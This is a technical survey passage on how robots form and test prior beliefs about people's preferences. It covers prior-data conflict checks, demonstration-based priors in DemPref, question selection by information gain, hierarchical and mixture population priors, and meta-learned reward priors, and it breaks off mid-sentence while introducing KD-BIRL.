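Power-scaling can't detect a problem with a flat prior, because a flat prior raised to any power is still flat. The uniform prior in the search task would pass the test, even though it leads to bad advice for careful people at the first door. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. If the prior represents real knowledge, a conflict may be a reason to check the data or the choice model for errors.

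### Surprising people and surprising populations

A different kind of check tests whether the data are surprising under the prior. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, calculate the probability, averaged over the prior, of a result no more probable than the observed one. In their example, the prior puts the success rate at about one fifth. Nine successes in ten trials give a p-value of 0.000117, which indicates a conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

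This check would miss the mistaken prior if it were applied to a single person in the search task. Suppose someone chooses alone at three doors with a threat probability of 0.7 and uses protection every time. The mistaken prior assigns a probability of 0.1 to a weight of 0.8, and people with that weight nearly always use protection, so the result isn't very surprising, with a p-value of about 0.21. The robot can't tell from one person whether the prior is wrong about people in general or is right and this person belongs to the minority with a weight of 0.8.

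The check works much better when it combines choices from several people. If ten people each make one unaided choice at such a door, each has a 0.14 probability of using protection under the mistaken prior. If seven of them use it, the p-value is about 0.00008. By pooling the robots' records, a designer can therefore find out that a prior is wrong for a population long before knowing each person's weight accurately.

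Evans and Moshonov recommend checking the data-generating model before the prior, because more data can overcome a bad prior but not a bad model. In the search task, this would mean testing the choice rule before blaming the prior. In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead measure how far the posterior has moved from the prior and compare that with the movement expected under the prior. They note that inferences can be expected to be robust to the choice of prior only if the prior and the data do not conflict.

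A prior's strength can also be expressed as a number of observations. *Being an informed Bayesian* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2014) compares the uncertainty left by a prior with that left by a default one. A prior that agrees with the data is equivalent to having some extra observations, while one that conflicts with the data can be equivalent to having fewer. In one case the paper describes, the conflict makes a result based on 100 data points only as certain as one based on 70 points and the default prior.

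A simpler version for the search task divides the log-odds of the prior by the evidence in one observation. Prior odds of seven to one equal the evidence from 0.4 of an unaided use of protection, or from 5.6 acceptances at a trust of 0.7, so the same prior is weak in the first setting and strong in the second. In *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020) distinguish more generally between how much information a prior contains and how much it affects a particular inference. They argue that measuring the effect requires the actual data.

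### Whether human-robot studies vary the initial belief

The calculations above suggest that human-robot experiments should vary the prior and the kind of evidence separately. The available studies do this only in part. Bhat and Shi used an informed prior in one experiment and a flat prior in the other, but with different participants. Rerunning the inference on each participant's existing records with both priors would show how long the estimates differed, but not what people would have done if the robot had given different advice.

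In the human trials in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, a robot's wrong assumption about its partner's attitude to risk also lowered ratings of its trustworthiness and made trust decline over time. The robot's wrong belief stayed fixed, so these results don't show how quickly it could have corrected that belief.

In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (AAAI 2026), Li, Shi and colleagues study a robot's belief about what a simulated person wants and the person's estimate of that belief. The person uses this estimate to choose actions that teach the robot. In one of the two test environments, the person and the robot pick ingredients together while the robot tries to work out which dish the person has in mind.

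Li and colleagues varied the rationality coefficient in an experiment where the robot always started with a uniform belief. They randomised only the person's initial estimate of that belief, so the experiment doesn't test the robot's prior. The person's estimate matched the robot's belief after about 80 steps at a coefficient of 10, 140 steps at 5 and 260 steps at 1. At 0.5, the estimate kept oscillating for all 500 steps.

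These step counts measure agreement about what the robot believes, not whether the robot is right. With a coefficient of 10, the two beliefs agreed more closely than with 5, but the robot was less confident of the person's true preference. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are less inclined to choose actions that teach. For learning to succeed, they require the sum of log likelihood ratios in favour of the true preference to grow without limit, as the log-odds rule implies. The sum then eventually outweighs any prior that doesn't rule that preference out.

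That rule doesn't explain the failure at 0.5, because noisier choices should only slow learning, not stop it, if the robot's likelihood is correct. One possible cause is that the robot doesn't know the person's estimate of the robot's belief, so the algorithm uses the robot's actual belief to approximate it when calculating the likelihood. While the two differ, the robot misreads the person's actions, and at a low coefficient it may get too little good evidence to correct the errors.

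*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) changes the robot's prior separately for each group of features. If the person paid attention to a feature while teaching the robot, the method keeps what the robot learned about that feature's weight. Otherwise, it makes the prior flat, so the answers to the robot's later questions determine the weight.

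## A prior built from the same person's demonstrations

The informed prior in the search task came from other people's choices. A robot can also build a prior by watching the person it will work with do the task before it asks them anything. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called DemPref. The person first steers the robot through the task by remote control. The robot turns this demonstration into a distribution over reward weights, then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) describes the method more fully and changes how the robot picks its questions.

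A demonstration covers the whole task at once but may be clumsy. Choosing between two movements is easier than producing one, so people's choices are more reliable, but each provides at most one bit of information. Palan and colleagues note that a robot that learns only from such choices usually takes a long time to find roughly the right region of weights, and then learns quickly. They use the demonstration to shorten this initial search.

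### From a demonstration to a prior

DemPref scores a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, by w·Φ, the weighted sum of its features. The weights can be negative, and their squares add up to at most one. Before any demonstration, the robot gives every such list of weights the same probability. It then applies this likelihood:

P(demonstration | w) ∝ exp(βᴰ × w·Φ(demonstration))

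βᴰ is a rationality coefficient for demonstrations only. Multiplying the likelihoods of several demonstrations gives the distribution with which the robot starts its questions:

starting belief ∝ exp(βᴰ × w·(sum of Φ over the demonstrations))

This prior favours weights that point in the same direction as the demonstrated features, and a larger βᴰ strengthens that preference. If the feature vector has magnitude 50 and βᴰ is 0.02, the default in the experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, the most favoured weights are about seven times as probable as their exact opposite. With βᴰ at 0.2, they are about 485 million times as probable. Three identical demonstrations have the same effect as one demonstration with βᴰ tripled.

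Like Ramachandran and Amir's formula, this one leaves out a divisor that depends on w, so the robot never compares the demonstration with the other trajectories the person could have produced. Even an excellent demonstration has an average distance to the goal above zero, so the formula as written raises the weight on distance, as if the person liked being far from the goal. A designer can remove most of this error, at least when βᴰ is low, by measuring each feature relative to its average over the possible trajectories.

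### Choosing the next question

The likelihood of a person's answer to a question about two trajectories follows the noisily rational choice rule, this time including its divisor. The rule uses w·Φ as the reward and a separate rationality coefficient, βᴿ. After each answer, the robot updates its belief and uses the new belief to choose the next pair. Palan and colleagues make this choice by "volume removal". For each possible answer, the robot averages 1 − P(answer | w) over its current belief, which gives the share of probability that the answer would remove before rescaling. It then picks the pair whose smaller share is largest.

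This favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, but a question can be unpredictable because it is pointless. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories is a best possible solution to the volume-removal problem. Either answer removes half of the probability, but it removes half from every candidate weight equally, so the belief doesn't change. They propose a different score:

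information gain = uncertainty about the answer under the current belief − average uncertainty about the answer if w were known

A question comparing two identical trajectories scores zero because both terms equal one bit. If half the candidate weights clearly favour A and the other half clearly favour B, the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily, so the question scores one bit. The second term therefore penalises questions that are hard for people. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that estimates its owner's preferred merging speed to be between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would split the range in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

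The robot can also subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when the penalty outweighs the benefit of even the best question.

### How many questions a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues tested the demonstration prior in three simulated tasks: driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot's arm while keeping the arm low. Each task had one simulated person with fixed weights. The robot received zero, one or three demonstrations and then asked questions chosen by volume removal. Palan and colleagues ran each condition eight times and measured alignment, the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the weights in the robot's belief. Alignment is 1 when all the weight vectors in the belief point in the true direction.

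| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration to match one demonstration plus 10 questions | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | Faster, but only for the first 10 questions |
| Spacecraft landing | 35 | Faster |
| Fetch arm | 20 | Slower, though still faster than with none |

One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 questions. The real Fetch arm needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, so asking ten fewer would cut the wait by seven and a half minutes, minus the time the demonstration took. Palan and colleagues describe runs of only 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 may come from longer runs or from extending the curves.

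Palan and colleagues attribute the setback on the Fetch arm to the difficulty of providing good demonstrations there, and explain that several poor ones concentrate the prior further from the true weights. However, a planning program generated these demonstrations using the true weights, so they were poor only to the extent that the program failed to find good movements. Human demonstrations could easily be worse. Palan and colleagues recommend using a single demonstration, which helped in all three tasks.

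### Teaching a real arm

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people, six of them with robotics experience, teach a real seven-jointed Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Every participant used two systems, in varying order. One was Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the robot's hand from a keyboard. The other was DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers had picked these amounts so that both systems learned about equally well from a simulated person. They then trained a robot on each set of learned weights and showed participants three of its movements in a changed version of the scene.

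Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better (p = 0.0201) and preferred DemPref for training a robot in the future (also p = 0.0201). They didn't rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had found the keyboard difficult and DemPref needed the keyboard only once. Several complained about the wait for each question, and one found the questions hard to understand.

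The robots trained by IRL did surprisingly badly, and many never tried to reach the goal. In several cases the learned weights overemphasized avoiding the block, so when the block was closer to the robot than in training, staying away from it was worth more than reaching the goal. Palan and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training scene. The keyboard may have contributed, because someone who can't steer precisely will leave a wide margin around the block, from which IRL would infer a strong dislike of collisions.

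The study supports asking questions in addition to watching demonstrations. It provides little evidence about the demonstration prior, because no group taught the robot by answering questions alone. The evidence that the prior reduces the number of questions needed comes from simulated people.

Bıyık and colleagues later tested the two ways of choosing questions with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using the real arm. Each participant answered 15 questions of each kind in mixed order for each task. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, but on the real arm that difference wasn't significant.

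### The same belief in either order

The prior in DemPref is a posterior that the robot has already computed from the same person's demonstrations. A prior built from other people's data can describe those people accurately and still be wrong about a new user. A demonstration prior avoids this problem because it uses evidence about the new user, but it goes wrong when the robot misinterprets the demonstrations. Data from more users can correct this only if the designer uses it to improve the robot's model of how people demonstrate. Demonstrations also take effort from each new user, which a prior from other people doesn't require. A designer can combine the two by starting with a prior based on other people, instead of a uniform one, and updating it with the new user's demonstrations.

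If the data are fixed, calling the demonstration a prior doesn't change the final belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods and their order doesn't matter. A robot that heard 15 answers and then watched the demonstration would reach the same belief as one that watched the demonstration first. If a likelihood is wrong, the belief will be equally wrong in either order.

The robot uses its belief to choose questions, so seeing a demonstration first can change what it asks. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the person answers without mistakes. One question separates 0.3 from the other two weights, and another separates 0.8 from the rest. Each would provide 0.92 bits of information on average. Now suppose a demonstration rules out 0.3 but fits the other weights equally well. The first question would then provide no information and the second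 would provide one bit, so a robot that has seen the demonstration asks the second and learns the weight. A robot that asks before seeing the demonstration may choose the first question, and the demonstration then adds no information.

Bıyık and colleagues state this as a theorem: starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. The demonstration contributes the same amount in both cases, and questions chosen with knowledge of it can't be worse than questions chosen without it. This holds for a single question. For a series, the proof also needs the robot's step-by-step choices to be at least as good overall as the series it would have chosen without the demonstration. A robot that looks only one question ahead might not meet this condition, and Bıyık and colleagues say that their one-step method has no such guarantee.

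Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people with random weights in each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions. Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came before the questions, but only slightly. A robot that ignored the demonstration did much worse than with either order, especially in the early questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from the information in the demonstration, and only a little from the better questions it made possible.

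### When the arm is hard to steer

These simulated people gave excellent demonstrations because the researchers used the best trajectory in a large collection. Real people often can't demonstrate a task that well. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) points out that robot arms with many joints are often too difficult to operate by hand, and that good demonstrations may require expertise. If a robot assumes that a person is more skilled than they are, it will mistake their awkward movements for preferences.

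Suppose a person can steer a robot arm along a low path, which has a time penalty of 10, or a high path, which has a height penalty of 10. Their weight on height is 0.8 and their weight on time is 0.2, so they prefer the low path. But the low path is hard to follow with a keyboard, so they demonstrate the high one. The robot starts with equal probabilities for height weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. It then repeatedly shows the person both paths and asks which is better. They no longer have to steer, so they choose the low path every time. The robot assumes a rationality coefficient of 1 for these answers.

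| Assumed βᴰ | Demonstrations | Probability of 0.8 if the person shows the low path | Probability of 0.8 if they show the high path | Answers needed after the high path to raise 0.8 above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.002 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.89 | 1 in 71 million | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 2 |

With no demonstration, the robot would need only one answer. After three clumsy demonstrations, it needs 23 more than that if βᴰ is 1, but only one more if βᴰ is 0.1. The lower value also makes the robot learn much less from a person who steers well, so βᴰ has to suit the person and the controls. Bıyık and colleagues use 0.02 in most of their experiments and 0.2 where the simulated person demonstrates without errors, while their choice rule for questions in effect uses a coefficient of 1. At 0.02, a difference in reward counts for a fiftieth as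 much in a demonstration as in an answer. This caution seems sensible, but none of their five sets of experiments varies βᴰ to test how much the results depend on it.

Lowering βᴰ limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause. Using this coefficient assumes that mistakes are random and average out over several demonstrations, but a keyboard that makes low paths difficult biases every demonstration toward high ones. Even with βᴰ at 0.1, the probability of the real weight falls from 0.24 after one high path to 0.12 after three, because the robot multiplies the likelihoods as if each demonstration were independent evidence, when the second and third mostly repeat the first one's error. A better likelihood would compare the demonstration only with paths that the person could have steered.

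Starting with an overconfident belief can also lead the robot to ask less useful questions. After three high paths at a βᴰ of 1, the robot considers only weights of 0.3 and 0.5 plausible, so the most informative question is one that separates those two. The person's answers will rule out 0.3, and the robot becomes almost certain of 0.5. It then expects to learn little from further questions, so if each question carries a penalty, it stops with the wrong weight. This stopping rule saves people time when the belief is sound, but it also ends the questions when the belief is confident and wrong.

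Palan and colleagues propose one remedy, called iterated correction. The robot shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories and asks the person to rank all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This lets the person directly indicate that another trajectory is better than the one they demonstrated. In simulation, Palan and colleagues tested the method with the best and the worst of 100 demonstrations. Starting from the worst, the ordinary version needed about 20 questions in the landing task and far more than 25 in the driving task to match what iterated correction achieved in 10. Starting from the best, it needed about 15 and 20. Iterated correction therefore helped more when the demonstration was poor, but Palan and colleagues didn't use it in their study with people.

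Even people with skilful control don't always demonstrate what they want from a robot. Bıyık cites a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. Their demonstrations would be fluent and repeatable, so a designer might raise βᴰ, which would make the robot more certain of the wrong preference.

### The starting belief in newer preference learning

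Newer methods don't always start from a demonstration. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CMA-ES-IG, an algorithm that learns from people's rankings of robot movements. The algorithm takes a prior over the person's weights as input, but the paper doesn't specify its distribution, and the experiments use no demonstrations. The simulated people's true weights come from a unit ball, the same region that DemPref's uniform distribution covers.

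In this algorithm, the prior over the weights doesn't affect which movements the robot asks the person to rank. The robot draws possible movements from a separate bell-shaped distribution over their features, groups them into clusters, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. Each ranking updates the belief about the weights and moves the feature distribution towards the movements the person liked. A better prior would improve only the robot's estimate of the weights. The starting centre of the feature distribution does affect what the person sees, and the features of a demonstration would be a natural choice for it, though Dennler and colleagues don't try this.

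They compare the algorithm with information gain and with CMA-ES, the ordinary search method it builds on. For each number of features, 100 simulated people each ranked 30 sets of four movements. The table shows alignment averaged over the whole session, so a method that learns faster scores higher.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
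| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain learns faster than CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 features and more slowly with 16 or 32. CMA-ES-IG also computes questions much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per question with 32 features, compared with about 6 seconds for information gain. All three methods learn much more slowly as features are added, and at 32 even the best averages only 0.52. A demonstration gives information about every weight, so it might be most useful when there are many features, but DemPref's tests of how many questions a demonstration saves used tasks with only a few.

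Dennler and colleagues also report that in four simulated robot tasks with four features each, CMA-ES-IG's average alignment was never more than 0.03 below that of the other methods. Their figures conflict for one task, choosing a robot's voice. The main results give 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, a gap of 0.05, while the appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94.

Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach an arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures. They rated CMA-ES-IG more adaptive than information gain, but not significantly easier to use. Overall, they preferred CMA-ES-IG and ranked information gain last. Dennler and colleagues explain that information gain selects movements that score equally well under the robot's current estimate. As the estimate approaches the person's true weights, these movements tend to have rewards close to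 zero, so the robot seems to make no progress even as it learns what the person wants.

If that explanation is right, a good demonstration prior in DemPref would lead the robot to begin by showing movements that the person doesn't much like, because the estimate is already close to the true weights before the first question. Someone who had just demonstrated the task well could reasonably conclude that the robot had learned nothing from the demonstration.

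## Priors learned from other people and other tasks

A robot that has worked with many people can use what it learned from them when it meets someone new. Bhat and Shi did this in the search game by averaging the distributions they had inferred for 45 earlier participants. A hierarchical model does it more carefully. It treats each person's reward weights as a random draw from a population distribution, which the robot also has to learn. The robot starts with a hyperprior, a probability distribution over possible populations, and the model then has three levels:

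hyperprior → population distribution → each person's weights → each person's choices

The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about each person's weights from that person's choices, which in turn updates its belief about the population. Its current belief about the population distribution then serves as the prior for a new person's weights.

A hierarchical model handles uninformative data better than averaging does. When everyone in a group had a health weight of 0.8 but half of them made choices that revealed nothing about it, averaging gave that weight a probability of only 0.67. In the hierarchical model, people whose choices fit every weight equally well don't affect the population estimate. Suppose the group has 44 members, 22 of whom made informative choices, and the hyperprior makes every split of the population among weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 equally probable. The expected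 share of people with a weight of 0.8 is then (22 + 1) ÷ (22 + 3), or 0.92.

### How strongly the population pulls on an individual

The effect on one person is easiest to calculate with normal distributions. Suppose people's health weights have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. Each observation gives the robot the person's weight plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Choices at doors are less direct than this, but the same principle applies. If the robot knows m and s, its estimate after n observations is:

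estimate = (n × average of the person's observations + k × m) ÷ (n + k), where k = (0.3 ÷ s)²

The population therefore counts as k extra observations, all equal to m. If people differ little (s = 0.1), k is 9, so the person's own data and the population mean get equal weight after nine observations. If s = 0.3, k is 1, so this takes one observation.

Statisticians call this pull towards the mean "shrinkage". For someone whose weight is 0.3 from the population mean, the estimate after nine observations is still off by 0.15 on average when s = 0.1, but only by 0.03 when s = 0.3. For s = 0.1, the table shows the root-mean-square error, which includes random error as well as shrinkage.

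| Observations | Person's own data only | With the population, person at the mean | With the population, person 0.3 from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 81 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Data from other people greatly improves the robot's estimate of a typical person's weight, especially at the start. It even helps slightly for the unusual person after one observation, because a single reading is so noisy. From the second observation on, the robot would estimate the unusual person's weight better if it ignored everyone else.

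If the model is right and s = 0.1, only about one person in 370 is at least 0.3 from the mean. After nine observations, the shared prior halves the average squared error across the population and improves the estimate for everyone within 0.17 of the mean, which is about 92% of people. A designer who looks only at average accuracy will favour the shared prior and may not notice that it makes the estimates worse for the other 8%.

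The robot also has to learn the spread s, which takes repeated observations of the same people. With one observation from each of 45 people, the readings have a variance of about 0.10, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.01 reflects real differences between people. The standard error of that variance is about 0.02, so the robot can't tell a spread of 0.1 from no spread. With 100 observations per person, it could estimate the spread to within roughly 0.01.

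If the robot underestimates s, it pulls its estimates for unusual people too strongly towards the mean. A designer can guard against this by limiting k. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, builds starting beliefs from groups of earlier users and gives those beliefs a fixed weight, however much history they are based on. In the example, lowering k from 9 to 3 would halve the unusual person's average error after nine observations, from 0.15 to 0.075, but raise the typical error for people at the mean from 0.05 to 0.075.

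### Learning the population and its members together

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) applied the hierarchical model to IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe it in terms of tasks, but the mathematics is the same whether the demonstrations come from one expert with different goals or from several experts who do the same task with different preferences.

Their reward-policy model gives each task a reward function whose values over the states are non-negative and sum to one. These values come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares of a whole. The expert follows the noisily rational choice rule, and the rationality coefficient has its own prior. Fixing the total keeps the size of the rewards separate from the coefficient, and estimating the coefficient reduces the risk that a wrong value will distort the inferred rewards.

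The simplest algorithm for this model works by guessing:

1. Draw a possible population from the hyperprior.
2. From that population, draw a reward function and a rationality coefficient for each task.
3. Calculate the probability of each task's demonstration under these draws, and multiply the probabilities together to get the weight of the guess.
4. After many guesses, estimate each task's reward function by the weighted average of its draws.

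A long demonstration is very improbable under almost every guess, so the algorithm wastes most of its computation. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the algorithm very inefficient with demonstrations of 1,000 or 10,000 steps.

They also propose a policy-optimality model, because they consider it awkward to assume a particular choice rule. The designer instead specifies a prior on how far the expert falls short of the best possible behaviour. The algorithm infers the expert's policy from the demonstration, calculates how far that policy would fall short under each candidate reward function, and gives more probability to the reward functions where the shortfall is small. This model made much better use of the long demonstrations.

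In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf split ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks, each set in a small chain of states. The reward-policy model's advantage over an imitator grew with the number of tasks. This may be partly because the imitator lacked data, since ten tasks left only one demonstration for each.

Their larger experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared the multitask model with their earlier one from *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward function. The earlier model found policies that lost less reward than the expert's own noisy behaviour, and the multitask model did clearly better than the earlier model. The multitask model's advantage grew as they added tasks,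 while the earlier model slowly got worse. The paper shows the losses only in graphs.

These results support modelling the differences between tasks, but the test favoured the model because the simulated tasks came from the kind of population it assumes. The earlier model also treats everyone as identical, so beating it doesn't show how much a robot gains from a shared prior compared with learning about each person separately. The shrinkage example suggests that this gain would be large when each person gives one short demonstration and would get smaller as they give more.

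### When people fall into groups

A normal distribution suits a population with one typical preference. But if half the people have a health weight of 0.3 and half have 0.8, a fitted normal distribution would make the mean, 0.55, the most probable weight, although nobody has it.

The robot's first recommendation could then suit nobody. Suppose a third option, at a door with a threat probability of 0.7, has expected costs of 3.5 units of health and 4 units of time. For a weight of 0.55, this compromise has an expected cost of 3.7, compared with 3.9 for walking in and 4.5 for full protection. But everyone with a weight of 0.3 would prefer to walk in, and everyone with a weight of 0.8 would prefer full protection. The compromise is still the best first recommendation if the robot can't tell the groups apart, because it has the lowest average cost.

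A better model of the population helps the robot tell people apart sooner. With a mixture model, the robot assumes that each person belongs to one of several types and infers which one. Its first recommendation here is the same, because the mixture's mean is also 0.55, but it learns faster. The table shows the estimated weight for someone whose readings average 0.8, with the same observation noise of 0.3.

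| Observations | Normal prior | Mixture of two types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The mixture can fail badly for someone who belongs to neither type. If a person's weight is 0.5, a robot that allows only 0.3 and 0.8 will eventually become certain of 0.3, the closer of the two. Giving each type its own spread of weights avoids this.

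*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which concerns language models, fits a mixture of normal distributions to earlier users' sessions and uses it as a prior. The prior guides the questions only while it predicts those earlier users' choices better than a learner that treats each user separately. This test protects new users from a poor model of the population, but it doesn't protect those who are unlike the earlier users, because it uses only the earlier users' choices.

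In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn a few reward models, one for each type of preference, and assign each user to one of them. One reason they don't train a separate policy for every user is that powered exoskeletons for medical use in the United States must go through software validation and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for each policy. Their method, PREC, alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best fits their ratings and refitting each model to its users' ratings. The refitting also gives a little weight to everyone else's ratings, so that a model with few users doesn't overfit.

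Kim and colleagues tested PREC on 30 simulated users in each of four simulated walking and running tasks. Each user had three preference weights, for example on stability and energy use, and rated 50 short movements as good or bad. The table shows how well the methods recovered groups of users with similar true weights. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

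| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Estimate each user's weights, then group the users | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Estimating each user's weights before grouping users works almost as well as PREC when there are two groups but much worse when there are five, even though it was given the true features and PREC wasn't. With so few ratings, the individual estimates are noisy, and sorting users into finer groups requires more accurate ones. Learning the groups and rewards together avoids relying on those estimates, just as a hierarchical model avoids averaging separate posteriors.

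With three or five groups and error-free ratings, PREC produced policies that scored higher than either a single shared policy or individual policies in all four tasks, both for the average user and for the worst-off 30%. The pattern largely held when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the ratings. They haven't yet tested PREC with real people or physical robots. PREC also doesn't learn how a person differs from their group, though a robot could use the group's reward as a prior and keep learning about the individual. *StARS* (2026) takes a more individual approach, using methods from recommendation systems to estimate from a few interactions which robot actions each person considers socially appropriate.

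### A starting point learned from many tasks

An average over tasks can be as unhelpful as an average over people. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) found this in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which used neural networks to compute rewards from images. Such a network has far too many parameters to learn from a few demonstrations, so the researchers looked for a good starting point for the parameters.

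Their method, MandRIL, trains on many tasks. For each one, it adjusts the network slightly to fit a few demonstrations, then checks how well the adjusted network explains other demonstrations of the same task. It changes the network's starting point to improve that fit. The starting point therefore only has to give a reward function that a few demonstrations can quickly make good, even if that function isn't good for any task at first.

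Xu and colleagues explain that this resembles a prior because, in a linear model, taking a few adjustment steps from a starting point is equivalent to finding the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred there. Fewer or smaller steps correspond to a narrower prior. The equivalence is exact only for some simple likelihoods, and they call it a coarse approximation for deep networks. MandRIL also returns a single reward function rather than a full posterior, so it doesn't show how uncertain the robot should be.

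They tested the method in simulated houses, where an agent had to either go to an object or place, or pick something up and move it elsewhere. The agent practised on 1,004 tasks and received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows success rates for new tasks in houses the agent had seen before.

| Starting point | Pick up and move | Navigate | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
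| Pre-trained on the average of all tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| MandRIL before any demonstration | 6.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% |

The averaged starting point did worse than a random one, an effect called negative transfer. MandRIL used the same earlier tasks and improved on a random start, mostly on the harder pick-up tasks, but its reported total doesn't match its results for the two kinds of task. The other rows imply that about half of the tasks involved navigation, which would make MandRIL's total about 72% and its advantage over a random start about six points instead of twelve. MandRIL also did better than a random start on both kinds of task in houses the agent had never seen.

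Before it had any demonstrations, MandRIL succeeded in only about a fifth of the tasks. Its prior was therefore good for learning from demonstrations but poor for acting without them. A robot that has to help someone before observing them would need a prior trained for that purpose.

In a simpler navigation game, MandRIL did much better than the alternatives with fewer than 10 demonstrations, but learning from a random start caught up at about 20. This matches the shrinkage example, in which a shared prior matters less as we collect more of a person's own data. Both experiments varied the task but not the person, so they don't show how well the method would learn from differences in human values.

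### From a short assembly to a longer one

A robot can also learn from the same person doing a different task. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this with 19 graduate students. Each student assembled a small practice model in six steps and a model aeroplane in 17, in whatever order they preferred. The researchers varied which assembly came first and didn't tell the students that one would be used to predict the other.

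Nemlekar and colleagues described every action with features that apply to both assemblies. Two features record whether an action uses the same part or the same tool as the previous one. The other four record whether the student does physically or mentally demanding actions early or late, based on the student's own effort ratings. They used IRL to infer each student's weights from the practice assembly, then used these weights to predict each next step of the aeroplane assembly.

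| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick an available action at random | 0.543 |
| Use the features with random weights | 0.828 |
| Use the student's weights from the practice task | 0.866 |

Predictions using the student's own weights were significantly better than those using random actions (p < 0.001) or random weights (p = 0.008). But random weights achieve about 88% of the improvement over random actions. The student's own weights add the remaining 0.038, or about two thirds of a correct prediction per aeroplane. Most of the useful prior knowledge therefore seems to be in the choice of features, which the designers made for everybody. The student's own weights help more at the first step, where predictions using them were correct for 11 of the 19 students, compared with an expected one in three for either random method.

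The study doesn't compare a student's own weights with the average weights of the other 18. If the average did equally well, a robot could skip the practice assembly. Nemlekar and colleagues could test this with the data they already have.

Two students' cases show different ways the transfer can fail. One student's last three practice actions happened to be more mentally demanding than the first three, so the algorithm inferred a preference for leaving mentally demanding actions until late. The student didn't follow this preference when assembling the aeroplane. Another student left a propeller part until the end, apparently because the propellers might break during the other steps. Nothing in the practice assembly was similarly fragile, so the features didn't include fragility.

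The robot could recover from the first mistake if it treated the practice weights as a prior and updated them during the real assembly, instead of keeping them fixed. As in the shrinkage formula, the more a person's weights vary from task to task, the less the practice weights should count. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses a cruder rule. When a person answers a question about one task, the robot updates its beliefs about every sufficiently similar future task as if the answer had been about that task. An answer therefore counts either fully or not at all for each task, whereas a hierarchical model would reduce its influence gradually as tasks become less alike.

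### Putting earlier data into the likelihood

Earlier data can also teach the robot how people with particular values behave. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, use them this way. Their method needs earlier demonstrations for which the demonstrator's reward function is already known. It then replaces the usual choice rule with an estimate from these data:

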